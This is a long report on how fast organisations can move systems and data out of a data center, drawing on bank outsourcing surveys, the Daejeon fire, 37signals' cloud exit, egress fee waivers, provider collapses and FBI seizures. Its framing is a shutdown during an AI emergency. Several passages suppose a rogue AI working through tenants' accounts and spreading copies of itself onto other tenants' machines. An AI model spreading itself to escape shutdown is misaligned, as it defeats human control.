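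Supervisors collect data on how hard it would be for banks to leave their suppliers. In the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), banks rated 82% of their critical outside services as difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. They rated 95% of those as difficult or impossible to bring in-house. The percentages are shares of spending. The 82% is made up of 73.7% rated difficult and 8.6% rated impossible, the latter down from 12.5%.

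At the end of 2022, banks said they could not replace 5% of their critical outside contracts and could not bring 20% in-house, according to Morgan Lewis' *Outsourcing and its risks are a top priority* (2024). The ECB (2024) counted 10,427 such contracts, so about 520 were irreplaceable. Those 5% of contracts made up 12.5% of the spending, which suggests that they tend to be large.

These ratings are limited evidence about a shutdown. Banks graded themselves, and the figures cover payment processing and cash handling as well as computing. The ratings also don't include times, so replacing a "difficult" service might take three months or three years. And a bank that can't replace its provider may still be able to move easily to another of that provider's regions, which is all it would need to do if one region closed.

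Under DORA, European supervisors also collected registers of financial firms' technology contracts in 2025 to decide which technology companies to oversee directly, as Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* describes. An authority could use these registers to find out quickly which banks rely on a given provider, but not which of its data centers they use.

The ECB advises banks to make sure the notice and transition periods in their contracts are long enough for their exit plans, but it does not say how many months an exit should take. This advice works when a bank leaves by choice or a provider ends a contract in the normal way, but a shutdown order might cut both periods short.

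A bank that restores its core business within hours may still need months to restore everything else. South Korean financial regulations give financial companies 3 hours to restore their core business and insurers 24 hours, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, a plan for overhauling the government's computing by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026). Shinhan Bank told the committee's task force that it plans to restore core work within 3 hours, important work within days, sensitive work within weeks and everything else within months.

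### Public agencies and the Daejeon fire

The committee wrote its plan because of a fire at a government data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025. The fire is the most thoroughly documented public case of agencies losing a shared building. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries when one caught fire, and the fire destroyed one computer room on the fifth floor. All 709 government systems in the building stopped.

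The fire started at about 8:15 p.m. Operators cut power to the burning room at 11:02 p.m. and shut down the building's systems between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning. That last step took three and a half hours, a rough idea of the notice that an orderly stop of a whole building might need. Technicians then had to repair the cooling and restart the network before they could restore any systems, even those in rooms that had not burned. They began restoring systems at 8 p.m. on September 28, almost two days after the fire broke out.

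At the end of September, the government expected the remaining 574 services to return within one to two weeks, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that 260 of the 709 systems were restored by October 13, and 631 by October 31, 35 days after the fire. The 631 included all 40 top-priority systems. The National AI Strategy Committee counts 693 systems restored in Daejeon by November 14. The last 16, which officials had moved to another government data center in Daegu, were restored by December 30, 95 days after the fire.

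Moving those 16 systems is the closest thing in this record to an evacuation. Officials had chosen 20 candidates and begun moving some of them by October 13, so the moves took about 11 weeks, while ministers, the press and the public waited. Some of that time was spent waiting for funding, because the cabinet did not approve the 19.6 billion won for moving 15 of the systems until November 11. The government ordinarily allows much longer. It now wants to close the Daejeon center by 2030 and move everything out in stages, starting in the second half of 2026 with about 50 systems that can go to private clouds without a lengthy study.

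Recovery was slow largely because of poor preparation. None of the systems in the government's data centers had a live second site. An official there told the task force that many had no recovery system and that copies were often out of date, so staff had to restore backups by hand and buy new equipment. In March 2024, one agency had asked for a recovery site for a top-priority system. The data center operator refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy on such sites.

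Recovery from the Daejeon fire was slower in one respect than recovery from a planned shutdown would be, because fire, smoke and dust damaged equipment that an authority would leave intact. But the agencies could go back into the building. If investigators had sealed it, the government would have had to move hundreds of systems instead of 16.

South Korea has since drafted recovery targets. The most important systems, such as the resident register, are to return within an hour, essential public services within 3 to 12 hours, and important administrative systems within 1 to 5 days. Ordinary websites and office tools will have only remote backups. Cost helps explain why the targets differ. In 2026 the government is paying for 13 live second sites, at about 16 billion won each, and 121 arrangements that copy only the data, at about 0.8 billion won each.

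Agencies that copy only their data may struggle to meet the five-day limit. One task force member objected that an agency that first had to buy servers could not meet it under government purchasing rules, though the same member thought five days was too generous for a system in the cloud. For essential services, the task force proposed keeping at least 20% of the system ready at the second site, which means the agency would still have to find capacity for the rest on the day of the failover.

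The national health insurer told the task force that its standby systems take an average of an hour and a half to start, half the three hours it plans for. With only remote backups, it plans for a recovery time of four weeks or more, while AWS's planning figure for that level of preparation is under 24 hours. Much of the gap is probably because AWS assumes that a customer can rent new machines at once, whereas an organisation that owns its servers has to buy and install them. An authority that relied on AWS's figure could underestimate the time some agencies need by a factor of almost 30.

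### How a drill differs from a shutdown

In most of the tests above, the organisation chose the date. For the San Jose test, Dropbox had about 30 people on a video call, staff in each building, spare parts in case a cable broke, and photographs of the wiring. It could also plug the fibre back in, as it did in Dallas. A tenant whose building is about to lose power can't abandon a failed attempt and try again a few weeks later.

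Surprise drills remove some of this advantage. Dropbox once gave its staff an hour's notice of a failover. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state company with a recovery target of four hours, cuts power to its whole headquarters building without warning. It told the task force that such drills depend on the support of the organisation's head because they interrupt services. South Korea is making realistic recovery drills compulsory at least once a year for public bodies with a recovery site.

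However, no tenant can rehearse a shutdown in which all the other tenants are leaving too. Netflix, Facebook and Dropbox moved alone, into machines they had reserved or owned, over networks that were working normally. Organisations also have more reason to publish successful drills than failed ones, and several of the hospital figures come from companies selling the recovery service.

However, drills are in some ways slower than emergencies, because Facebook tries to run its tests without users noticing and so moves traffic gradually. In one test, it took about an hour to close messaging sessions, because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the other data centers. In a real disaster, operators can skip some of these precautions. When cut cables removed more than 85% of one data center's network capacity, Facebook's operators moved most user-facing traffic out in about 17 minutes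 and everything else within about an hour and a half.

Skipping precautions is riskier if the cause of the emergency can spread with the traffic. Veeraraghavan and colleagues warn that if malicious requests caused a failure, redirecting them to healthy data centers would spread it. Facebook therefore moves a small share of traffic first and watches what happens. If the AI had been working through tenants' accounts or sending requests to their software, tenants would need to make the same check, and failover would take longer than the fastest times in the table.

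| Sector | Level of preparation | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (Netflix) | Live second site | 7 minutes | Observed |
| Technology (Facebook) | Live second site | 110 minutes for all services | Observed in a real disaster |
| Technology (Dropbox) | Standby site | 4 to 5 minutes offline | Observed in drills |
| Hospital (LCMC Health) | Standby site | Under 20 minutes | Claimed |
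| Hospital (Cleveland Clinic) | Standby site | 8 hours for 200 applications | Claimed, with yearly tests |
| Bank (Shinhan) | Varies by system | 3 hours for core work, months for the least important | Planned |
| Agency (South Korean health insurer) | Standby site | 1.5 hours on average | Reported by the insurer |
| Agency (South Korean health insurer) | Remote backups only | 4 weeks or more | Planned |
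| Agencies (Daejeon, 40 top-priority systems) | Mixed, with no live second sites | Up to 35 days | Observed after a fire |
| Agencies (Daejeon, 16 systems moved to Daegu) | Mixed, with no live second sites | Up to 95 days | Observed after a fire |

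## Planned cloud exits and the egress fee waivers

Netflix, Facebook and Dropbox all had other sites to run from before their drills began. A tenant without a second site has to build one, and companies that chose to leave a cloud give some idea of how long that takes. 37signals, which has documented its exit best, moved its applications, and later its stored files, from Amazon's cloud to its own machines.

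### Seven applications in eight months

37signals announced in October 2022 that it was leaving the cloud, arguing in *Why we're leaving the cloud* that renting computers is mostly a bad deal for a medium-sized business with steady growth. It ordered $600,000 worth of servers in February 2023, and its applications had left the cloud by June, according to *The Big Cloud Exit FAQ*. In *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years*, co-owner and technology chief David Heinemeier Hansson (2024) says seven applications moved and the hardware ultimately cost about $700,000. The company kept paying AWS until the end of 2023, when the last of its one-year commitments for computing and databases expired.

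37signals' *De-cloud and de-k8s* (2023) gives times for the first three moves. Tadalist, a to-do list and the company's smallest application, took just under six weeks, including time to build the tools for the later moves. Writeboard took less than two weeks. Backpack took about three weeks, partly because it handles incoming email and runs many scheduled jobs. Engineers had to rewrite the code that coordinates those jobs so that they could run on several machines without interfering with one another.

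The cutovers were short by comparison. For Writeboard, the engineers set up continuous copying from Amazon's database to databases in their own data center. On the day of the cutover, they made the old database read-only, made the new one writable, stopped the copying and changed the DNS records. This took 16 minutes, and they report no downtime.

Much of the other work was replacing services that AWS had supplied, such as database backups, DNS and the network that delivers pages to distant users. A tenant moving to another AWS region would find those services already there, so it might move faster than 37signals did. But in other ways 37signals had an easier job than most tenants would. According to the company's overview of its sites, it had been a customer of the same data center operator for more than a decade. It could wait a couple of weeks for new servers to arrive, and its staff had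 run their own hardware for years. A hospital that rents its records system from a software company may have no staff who could do this work.

### Five billion files

The stored files stayed in S3 because 37signals had signed a four-year storage contract in 2021. That contract ended on June 30, 2025, and Hansson (2025) calculated in *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit* that missing the date would cost $5,000 a day. The company had decided to leave the cloud more than two and a half years before the contract ended, but it spent much of that time waiting, so the delay is poor evidence of how fast it could have left.

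The company's figures for this move differ, but most can be reconciled. Hansson's total of almost 10 petabytes counts many files twice because they were stored in two regions, but only one copy of each had to move. Daer, the programmer who ran the transfer, puts the unique data at about 5 petabytes, in some 5 billion files averaging 1.1 megabytes. That file count and average size give 5.5 petabytes, which is close to both Daer's figure and Hansson's statement in March 2025 that "almost six" had to move.

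The dates and speeds differ because the plan changed. In March 2025, Hansson expected to use AWS's standard 60-day window and a 40 Gbps connection, and to spend at least three weeks copying. The company instead negotiated 90 days, used a 100 Gbps link, and finished copying in less than ten days. It couldn't use the link's full capacity because copying at above about 80 Gbps began to disrupt other traffic. At 80 Gbps, the transfer formula gives 6.4 days for 5.5 petabytes, which is closer to the actual time than its estimate at 100 Gbps.

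Before copying anything, the company changed its applications to save each new file both in S3 and in the new storage. It then needed a list of the older files. AWS can produce an inventory of an S3 bucket at most once a day, and Daer recommends using the one from the day before the double saving began. Any file saved after that inventory but before the double saving would be missing from both the list and the new storage, so the later checks have to catch it.

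Software then split the list into batches of about 10 GB, roughly half a million for 5 petabytes. It grouped files by total size rather than number because a machine copying a batch of tiny files would leave part of the connection idle. Hundreds of copying jobs ran at once, each recording what it had done. Daer stopped to investigate unfamiliar errors instead of having the software retry automatically, because some turned out to be real faults.

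The next stage was reconciliation, which took as much effort as the copying because someone had to list billions of files in both stores, match the lists, and explain and resolve every discrepancy. The copying tool compared checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the contents do. Reading every file back from the new storage would have been a stricter test, but it would have used bandwidth needed for copying, so Daer did it only for a sample of batches.

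Daer repeated the copy until a run found nothing left to transfer. The company then stopped saving new files to S3, ran the comparison again, and removed permission to write to S3 so any forgotten program still writing to it would fail visibly. It deleted the old files last, which Daer found the most nerve-racking step because it was irreversible.

If an authority destroys or seals the machines, the tenant loses its data just as it would through that deletion, except that the authority picks the date. A tenant with three days' notice could spend all three copying data and check the copies later, but it could not go back for a file it had missed. That risk may be acceptable for ten-year-old scans but is much worse for current prescriptions, so the tenant should check those first, even if part of the archive is left uncopied.

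Daer also regrets that the company kept its older applications in one AWS account, because they all had to move within the same window, using a tool that worked for every one of them. With a separate account for each, the company could have moved them one at a time. A hospital that keeps its patient records and its staff newsletter in the same account may likewise have trouble moving the records out first.

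### Slower moves and failed ones

37signals was quick by the standards of large organisations. During a market investigation that ended in July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked customers how long switching clouds takes. The CMA's *Appendix N* reports their answers and the terms of the egress fee waivers. A financial institution expected a switch to take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees. A large supermarket said its simplest systems would take more than a month to move and its most complex could take over a year.

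Most of these answers are estimates by customers who were in no hurry, and some may have had reasons to tell a competition regulator that switching is hard. But customers who had switched also reported delays, including one that expected a month of work and needed about three. Even if urgency let the financial institution cut its estimate by 90%, it would still need more than five weeks.

| Organisation | What it moved | Time | Kind of figure |
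|---|---|---|---|
| 37signals | Writeboard, one small application | Under 2 weeks, with a 16-minute cutover | Observed |
| 37signals | Seven applications | About 8 months from the decision | Observed |
| 37signals | About 5 petabytes of files | Under 10 days of copying, in a 90-day window | Observed |
| Unnamed company | Its US business, from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's | March 2023 to September 2024 | Scheduled |
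| Unnamed financial institution | Applications and data, to another provider | 12 months | Estimated |
| Unnamed customer | Its cloud services, to another provider | About 4 months | Observed |

A bank told Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, that it would wind down one cloud gradually while building up its use of another, because a sudden switch would carry significant operational risk. A sudden switch had already gone badly at the British bank TSB, which moved its customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform over a single weekend in April 2018. Britain's financial regulators later found that the data had arrived successfully but that the platform failed immediately, disrupting branches, telephone banking and online accounts. TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, did not return to normal until December 2018. In 2022 the regulators fined it £48.65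 million.

TSB had prepared for years, whereas Twitter emptied a data center in Sacramento in a rush. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), staff told Musk in December 2022 that a safe move would take six to nine months, but he began pulling out servers within days. The service was unstable for the next two months, and Musk later called the closure a mistake. The company had believed its other data centers could take over, but its software contained some 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento. Dropbox had found a similar hidden dependency in Dallas, but it could reconnect the building.

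### Terms of the 2024 waivers

Egress fees used to be one of the costs of leaving a cloud. Google waived them for departing customers on January 11, 2024, AWS on March 5 and Microsoft on March 13. All three acted in response to the EU's new Data Act but made the offer worldwide. The table gives their standard terms as the CMA described them in 2025, though customers in Britain have since gained better terms.

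| Condition | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Customers moving everything, or everything in one service | Customers moving everything, with partial moves considered case by case | Customers moving everything |
| Approval | Before the move | Before the contract ends, with 60 days to move after approval | Request before the move, and a second request afterwards |
| Time allowed | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
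| What happens to the old account | Customer deletes what remains or closes the account | Customer ends the contract, except after a partial move | Customer cancels all subscriptions |
| When the customer gets the credit | After approval | After approval | After the move and the cancellation |
| Keeping a second copy elsewhere permanently | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

AWS allows extensions, which is consistent with 37signals' 90 days. Its fee waiver excludes some of its faster transfer routes, including Direct Connect (a private line into Amazon's network) and the Snow storage devices, according to the technology news site The Stack. 37signals already had Direct Connect lines, but Daer says it had to send its files over the public internet. The exclusion appears to affect only what AWS charges, so a tenant in a hurry could probably still use its private line and pay the fees.

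Many customers run both systems side by side during a move in case the new one fails, so some data crosses between the clouds more than once. AWS and Google base the credit on how much data the customer has stored, which pays for moving it once. Microsoft told the CMA that its credit also covers the repeated transfers, provided that the customer is leaving completely.

Few customers have used the waivers. The CMA redacted the exact figures but describes take-up as low relative to the size of the three companies' customer bases. Many of the requests Google received were mistakes by people closing accounts that held no data. AWS and Microsoft argue that customers would have rushed to accept the offer if fees had been keeping them from switching. The CMA considers the evidence inconclusive, because some customers may not know about the waivers, others may dislike the conditions, and technical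 obstacles may deter customers who want free egress. It also thinks 60 days is too short for many customers to complete a switch.

### The Data Act and the British changes of 2026

Most of the Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025. A cloud contract may require a customer to give up to two months' notice before switching. The transition should then take no more than 30 days, but if the provider can show that this is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition, and must have at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data.

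Here the customer gives notice to the provider, whereas a shutdown warning would go to the customer. The time limits stop a provider from delaying a customer's departure, but they don't oblige a government to wait until the customer has left. The final 30 days for retrieving data would be useless if the data center had no power. Still, the seven-month limit suggests that European lawmakers expected some ordinary switches to take far longer than any authority would wait in an emergency.

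The law also limits switching charges to the provider's own costs until January 12, 2027, and bans them after that date. This will matter most to customers of companies that did not waive the fees as Google, AWS and Microsoft did. IBM, for example, told the CMA that it would charge departing EU customers at cost until the deadline. Civo, a small British provider, abolished egress fees in 2024 for all its customers, not just those who were leaving.

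In Britain, where the Data Act does not apply, the CMA secured similar changes by negotiation. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a British customer switches even one service. They also agreed to lower fees for customers who use several clouds at once, and to offer direct connections between their data centers and those of rivals. Microsoft's waiver now also covers data leaving its British data centers over its faster premium network, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

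The changes are voluntary, and a Civo executive told The Stack that such promises are hard to enforce. After reviewing progress in October, the CMA said AWS and Microsoft could still do more to remove barriers to switching providers and using several clouds, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

### Would a waiver speed up an emergency exit?

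Waiving egress fees doesn't let critical tenants leave faster in an emergency, because the fees were never large enough to hold them up. The Stack reports that AWS waived a bill of $250,000 for 37signals, which works out at about 5 cents per gigabyte. At that rate, a hospital would pay about $10 to copy out a 210 GB extract of its most urgent records, $1,000 for 20 TB of core records, and $25,000 for a 500 TB imaging archive. Smaller customers pay more per gigabyte, but even at double the rate, a hospital would surely pay $2,000 to save its core records.

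The conditions are also poorly suited to an emergency. AWS turned down requests from some customers who had already begun moving and from others who had not given notice within 30 days of the switching date. A hospital told to leave by tomorrow could easily fail on both counts. It could still copy its data and pay the bill, so the approval process would delay it only if someone in the finance department insisted on waiting for an answer. Tenants' recovery plans should authorise staff to start copying first and pursue the refund later.

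The waivers suit customers who don't expect to return. If the shutdown might last only two days, deleting what remains in the old account would be unwise. Forrester's *AWS Joins Google Cloud In Removing Egress Costs* interprets both companies' announcements as covering one-way moves, and AWS says it will give extra scrutiny to accounts that request the waiver repeatedly. A tenant that left during one alarm, came back, and left again during the next might get no credit the second time.

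Many evacuating tenants wouldn't qualify for an exit fee waiver because they would stay with the same provider. The easiest move for an AWS customer is usually to another AWS region, where the same services are available. AWS charges for data sent between its regions, and its exit waiver covers only customers who move their data off AWS or off one of its services. It makes an exception for customers moving from Singapore to its newer regions in Malaysia or Thailand, so it can waive fees between regions. Providers could promise in advance to waive these fees for every tenant of a building under a shutdown order, without forms or deadlines. This would cost providers little and remove a possible cause of hesitation, though it would not make the data move any faster.

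Even when the egress fee is waived, a tenant still needs a connection, somewhere to put the data, and people who can make the software work there. Before copying anything, 37signals spent about $1.5 million on storage for its two sites. It also had to write its copying software. Daer thinks an average programmer could have written it, but they would still have needed time to test it on smaller applications, as 37signals did.

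The CMA expects coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves, to reduce the engineering work of switching cloud providers at least somewhat. If an agent can rewrite a hospital's configuration for another cloud overnight, that part of the evacuation could take hours instead of weeks. But staff would still have to check the result, and the hospital may not be able to use the agent if it runs in the data center that the authority is closing, or if officials are telling everyone to stop using its developer's models.

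### Keeping a second copy beforehand

A better argument for cheap egress is that it could encourage tenants to keep a second copy of their data elsewhere, long before any shutdown warning. The CMA makes the related point that using more than one provider could reduce disruption during cloud outages.

None of the three 2024 waivers covers continuing use of a second cloud, and AWS reserves the right to charge a customer if it finds that the customer used the free transfer for anything other than leaving AWS. A hospital that copied its records to Google every night while still running on AWS would pay the ordinary egress fee.

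European and British customers can get a discount on data transfer fees. The Data Act limits the fee for using two clouds in parallel to the provider's cost of transferring the data, but sets no date for abolishing the fee. AWS now offers British customers a rate no higher than its costs, according to *Continuing to support flexibility and control for UK customers* by DeVore, a lawyer at AWS. DeVore describes this as a rate for moving data between providers, so a hospital that keeps its second copy on its own servers might not qualify. Customers elsewhere, including American hospitals, have no such right.

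The discount would probably make little difference to the hospital. If 1% of its 20 TB changes each day, sending those 200 GB at 5 cents per gigabyte costs $10 a day, or about $3,650 a year, on top of $1,000 for the first copy. 37signals was paying just under $1.5 million a year to keep about 10 petabytes in S3, or roughly 15 cents per gigabyte a year. At that rate, storing 20 TB would cost $3,000 a year. A small hospital might pay several times as much for transfer and storage and still spend less than it would on a single engineer.

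Removing the egress fee would therefore save this hospital a few thousand dollars a year. That might persuade a finance director who was already close to approving a backup in another cloud, but it would have little effect on a decision about whether to build a standby site, because the servers, software licences and regular tests cost far more. The saving matters more to tenants with very large archives or with applications that constantly exchange data between two clouds.

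The new direct connections between providers may help more than the lower fees. A tenant that sets one up to send nightly copies has also tested a route out of the building, agreed who may use it and measured its actual speed. If a shutdown order comes, the tenant can send just the last day's changes over the same connection. The hospital in the example would send 200 GB instead of 20 TB, which would take under 3 minutes at 10 Gbps.

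## Closures, evictions and seizures at short notice

37signals knew years ahead when its storage contract would end. Other tenants have had to leave a working data center by a date someone else chose, usually because the provider had run out of money. In one case a provider evicted a customer, and in others the police seized the servers without warning.

### Providers that ran out of money

2e2 was a British IT contractor with data centers in Reading and Gateshead. Its customers included Vodafone, Citigroup and NHS trusts, according to Computer Weekly's *2e2 datacentre administrators hold customers' data to £1m ransom*. In January 2013 the company went into administration, a British insolvency procedure in which outside specialists take control. Digital Health's *2e2 in administration* (January 29, 2013) reported that Sussex Partnership, an NHS trust with a seven-year, £36.8 million contract,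 learned of this on a Tuesday morning.

2e2's administrators, from FTI Consulting, could not sell the business as a going concern, and on February 6 they laid off 627 people. They told data center customers that handing over everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks, because there was so much of it and they had to keep it secure. They had no money left to run the buildings in the meantime. Staying open until February 15 would cost £960,000, so they asked the 20 largest customers for £40,000 each and the others for £4,000 each. The Register's *Stricken 2e2 threatens data centres* (2013) reports that customers had to promise payment by 5 p.m. on February 8 or risk losing service at once.

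The administrators did not say how much data there was, but bandwidth alone probably doesn't explain the 16 weeks. A 10 Gbps connection could move about 12 petabytes in that time, which seems like a lot for a contractor of that size in 2013. Sorting out who owned what may have taken longer. 2e2 leased its servers from HP, and a source told The Register that each customer would have to work out which machines it was using, then take over the lease and pay what was outstanding. If 2e2 had 300 data center customers, finishing in 16 weeks would mean dealing with about four every working day.

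Staff were also a large part of the cost of staying open. The administrators budgeted about £253,000 for staff and £33,000 for rent, rates and utility bills, according to ChannelBiz's *2e2 Admins Ask Customers To Cough Up To Keep Data Centre Lights* (2013). If an authority left the power on during a notice period but sent the engineers home, tenants would find it much harder to leave.

Sussex Partnership paid its £40,000 and expected to be out by February 18, about three weeks after it heard the news. That was fast, but the trust was still in the early stages of its work with 2e2 and may have had little to move. A group of NHS bodies in north London refused to pay £4,000. It hired the 2e2 staff it needed on temporary contracts and had its own help desk running in under 24 hours, according to Digital Health's *Daisy to run 2e2 data centres* (2013). The group only had to keep its IT staffed,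 which is a much smaller job than moving systems out of a building.

On February 15, the day the money was due to run out, the owner of a private equity firm took over both data centers and hired the telecoms company Daisy to run them. Several large customers had already left, including the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. But Daisy's chief executive said several hundred remained, according to The Register's *Daisy Group battles to keep 2e2 managed services user base* (2013). Most tenants never had to evacuate, so the 16-week estimate was never tested.

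In mid-September 2013, Nirvanix, a Californian company that stored large files for other businesses, gave its customers two weeks, until the end of the month, to remove their data. Its customers included film and television companies and universities. Cerner, a health technology company, had planned to keep medical images there, but it is unclear whether any hospital still depended on Nirvanix when it closed. An analyst at the research firm Gartner advised customers to panic because they had no time to upgrade their connections or order large disks, according to InformationWeek's *Nirvanix Shutdown*.

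For large customers, the time needed to move data depended on where it was going. Some of Nirvanix's storage was in buildings run by CoreSite, which offered 10 Gbps connections to other storage services in the same building. InformationWeek's *Nirvanix Declares Bankruptcy; Customer Data Pours Out* reports that customers sending data elsewhere were more likely to get 1 Gbps. The largest customer that Aorta Cloud, a British partner of Nirvanix, helped to move had about 750 TB. By the transfer formula, moving that much takes 7 days at 10 Gbps and 69 days at 1 Gbps. Some large customers carried the disks out by hand instead.

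Nirvanix soon extended the deadline to October 15 and later extended it again, giving customers perhaps six weeks in all. It filed for bankruptcy on October 1. Three days later a judge approved a $1.1 million loan to keep it solvent while it sold its assets and moved its customers' data (Santo, 2013, *Bankrupt Nirvanix Gets Nod For $1M DIP, Plans Asset Sales*). The loan was less than 2% of the $70 million that investors had put into the company.

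Nirvanix's customers would have been unwise to rely on an extension. Within days of the shutdown announcement, Aorta said it had a "viable solution" that would keep the service going for most customers, according to ITPro's *Nirvanix cloud storage shutdown put off until at least 15 October*. Aorta later reviewed Nirvanix's finances and decided not to buy any of the company. A customer that had stopped copying its data after Aorta's first statement would have lost some of its few remaining weeks.

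CRN's *In Flight Or In Flux* gives the fullest account of what happened to the data. A reseller said that all its Nirvanix customers had moved, and Aorta's chief executive praised Nirvanix employees who kept helping although he believed many were no longer being paid. CRN describes no customer that lost data, but most of the people it interviewed sold migration or storage services, and a company that had lost its archive would have had little reason to contact a journalist. Nirvanix only stored files, so its customers had few applications to rebuild, and six weeks is a poor guide to how long a hospital would need for its records system.

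UKCloud more closely resembles a shared facility with critical tenants. It hosted systems only for the British public sector, and government departments, NHS trusts, police forces and local councils depended on it directly or through software companies. Anonymous sources told Computer Weekly that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, began telling customers to move at the start of October 2022 because it expected the company to collapse. On October 25 a court put UKCloud into liquidation and appointed an official receiver, a state official who handles insolvencies.

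By then the vast majority of departments that had used UKCloud were already on other systems, according to the Cabinet Office. Three weeks' warning is unlikely to explain that, but the company's accounts had shown more than a year earlier that it needed £30 million to keep trading. Smaller firms were less ready. *Cabinet Office warned of 'serious risk' to services* (Trendall, 2022) reports that one supplier of NHS software had estimated before the collapse that it would need three months to leave, but government funding was initially expected to last only about six weeks. In November the liquidators raised prices about sevenfold, backdated to the start of the month, and warned that they could not guarantee critical services for customers who didn't pay. A firm that had paid £50,000 a month for hosting now owed about £350,000. If it had gone bust, the hospitals using its software could have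 lost their systems even though the data center was still running.

The government kept the site open by promising to cover the receiver's costs. In *Notification of Contingent Liabilities* (Quin, 2022), Jeremy Quin, then the responsible minister, said a normal liquidation would not have allowed this protection of public services. Seven months after the collapse, he announced in *Contingent Liabilities* (Quin, 2023) that every customer had moved with "no unexpected disruptions to public services". He did not say when the last one left, so seven months is an upper limit on how long the moves took.

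Quin, however, was defending his own department's work. Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, later told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the bankruptcy of a local hosting provider had caused "real challenges and business continuity issues". He didn't name the provider, but he probably meant UKCloud.

The government provided £20 million, half of what it had feared, and had recovered £2.5 million by April 2024, according to PublicTechnology's *UKCloud collapse has cost Cabinet Office £17.5m so far* (2024). Over seven months, £20 million is about £94,000 a day, on top of what customers paid. 2e2's administrators had asked for about £96,000 a day. The two figures are close partly by luck, but the similarity suggests that a state could afford to keep a medium-sized provider open for months if money were the only obstacle.

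### Parler

Amazon removed Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, from AWS after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. It decided to do so on January 9, according to TheBlaze's *Judge denies Parler's request to force Amazon to reinstate website services*, and removed Parler on January 11, according to PBS's *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* (2021). Parler therefore had two days' notice at most. *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Amazon had already told Parler several times that its users' posts broke AWS's rules, so Parler had known for longer that it might have to leave.

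Parler told a federal court that without AWS it was "entirely unable to function online", according to Law Street Media's *Court Denies Parler's Request That AWS Reinstate Web-Hosting Services*. On January 21, the judge refused to make Amazon take it back. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that Parler had by then been off AWS for ten days and had only a bare-bones web page, which relied on a Russian-owned service.

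Some of that delay was technical, because Parler, which said it had 15 million accounts, had to set up its software and data on machines that AWS did not run. But it also had to find a company willing to take on a customer that Amazon had just expelled over violent posts. Parler relied on a Russian-owned service for even a simple page, which suggests that few companies were willing to host it. Nobody outside Parler can say how many of the ten days each problem took, so the outage is weak evidence of how long an ordinary tenant would need to rebuild.

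Other providers would normally welcome a hospital as a customer, but after an AI emergency they might hesitate in case the hospital's data brought a copy of the AI with it. A hospital with a contract and a tested backup at a second provider would be better off than one asking for space that day, though even the second provider might want to inspect the latest data before accepting it.

### Seizures without notice

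On April 2, 2009, FBI agents searched the premises of Core IP Networks, a hosting company in a shared building in Dallas. They appear to have taken every server there, including equipment belonging to about 50 businesses, according to *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009). The agents were investigating an alleged fraud of more than $6 million against the phone companies AT&T and Verizon. Their warrant identified a single cabinet as the target, according to Forensic Focus' *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*. Some of the tenants were phone companies, and some of their customers reportedly lost access to the 911 emergency number.

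After the FBI seized its servers in the Dallas data center raids, Liquid Motors, a tenant that managed stock lists for car dealers, asked a federal court to order their immediate return. The court refused within days (Zetter, 2009, *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*). The FBI defended the raids by pointing out that a judge had approved the warrants, and *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) describes a later indictment of 19 people. The investigation may well have been justified, but it left Liquid Motors, which was not a suspect, without its servers.

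Three weeks before the Core IP raid, the FBI raided another Dallas provider, Crydon, whose owner said it housed equipment for more than 300 customers, according to Data Center Knowledge. In 2011 agents looking for one customer of the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne took servers from a data center in Virginia. The company's chief executive said the agents also took machines belonging to dozens of unrelated customers, and that the websites of 120 companies were still down 35 hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). Investigators looking for copies of an AI would have more reason to take everything, because the AI could have spread to machines rented by other tenants.

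Users of the file storage site Megaupload lost access to their files for much longer after American prosecutors shut it down in January 2012 as part of a copyright case. One of its suppliers, Carpathia Hosting, was left with 25 petabytes of users' data on 1,103 servers, according to Silicon UK's *Prosecution Asks Megaupload Users To Buy Back Their Data*. Kyle Goodwin, a lawful user who ran a small business in Ohio filming sports, had kept his videos on Megaupload and on his own hard drive, which had crashed. Tenants with only a remote backup could lose access to their data in the same way if an authority closed the building that held the backup.

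When the government had finished examining the servers, it told Carpathia it could delete the contents. Carpathia asked the court to approve a way for users to retrieve their files first, according to the EFF, the digital rights group that represented Goodwin. Keeping the data cost Carpathia about $9,000 a day, or 36 cents per terabyte. At that rate, preserving a hospital's 20 TB of core records would cost about $7 a day. But somebody would have to pay to keep all the data on the servers, including that of tenants who never came back for it.

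Goodwin asked the court to order the return of his files. In the *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012), the government opposed making anyone but Goodwin pay for finding and copying them. His lawyers answered in a filing published by the EFF (2012) that the government should have either limited the seizure so that innocent users kept their access, or helped them get their files back promptly afterwards. Years later the court had still not decided his request. According to Complete Music Update, a company that had since bought Carpathia wanted to reuse the servers and warned that half might no longer work after sitting idle for so long.

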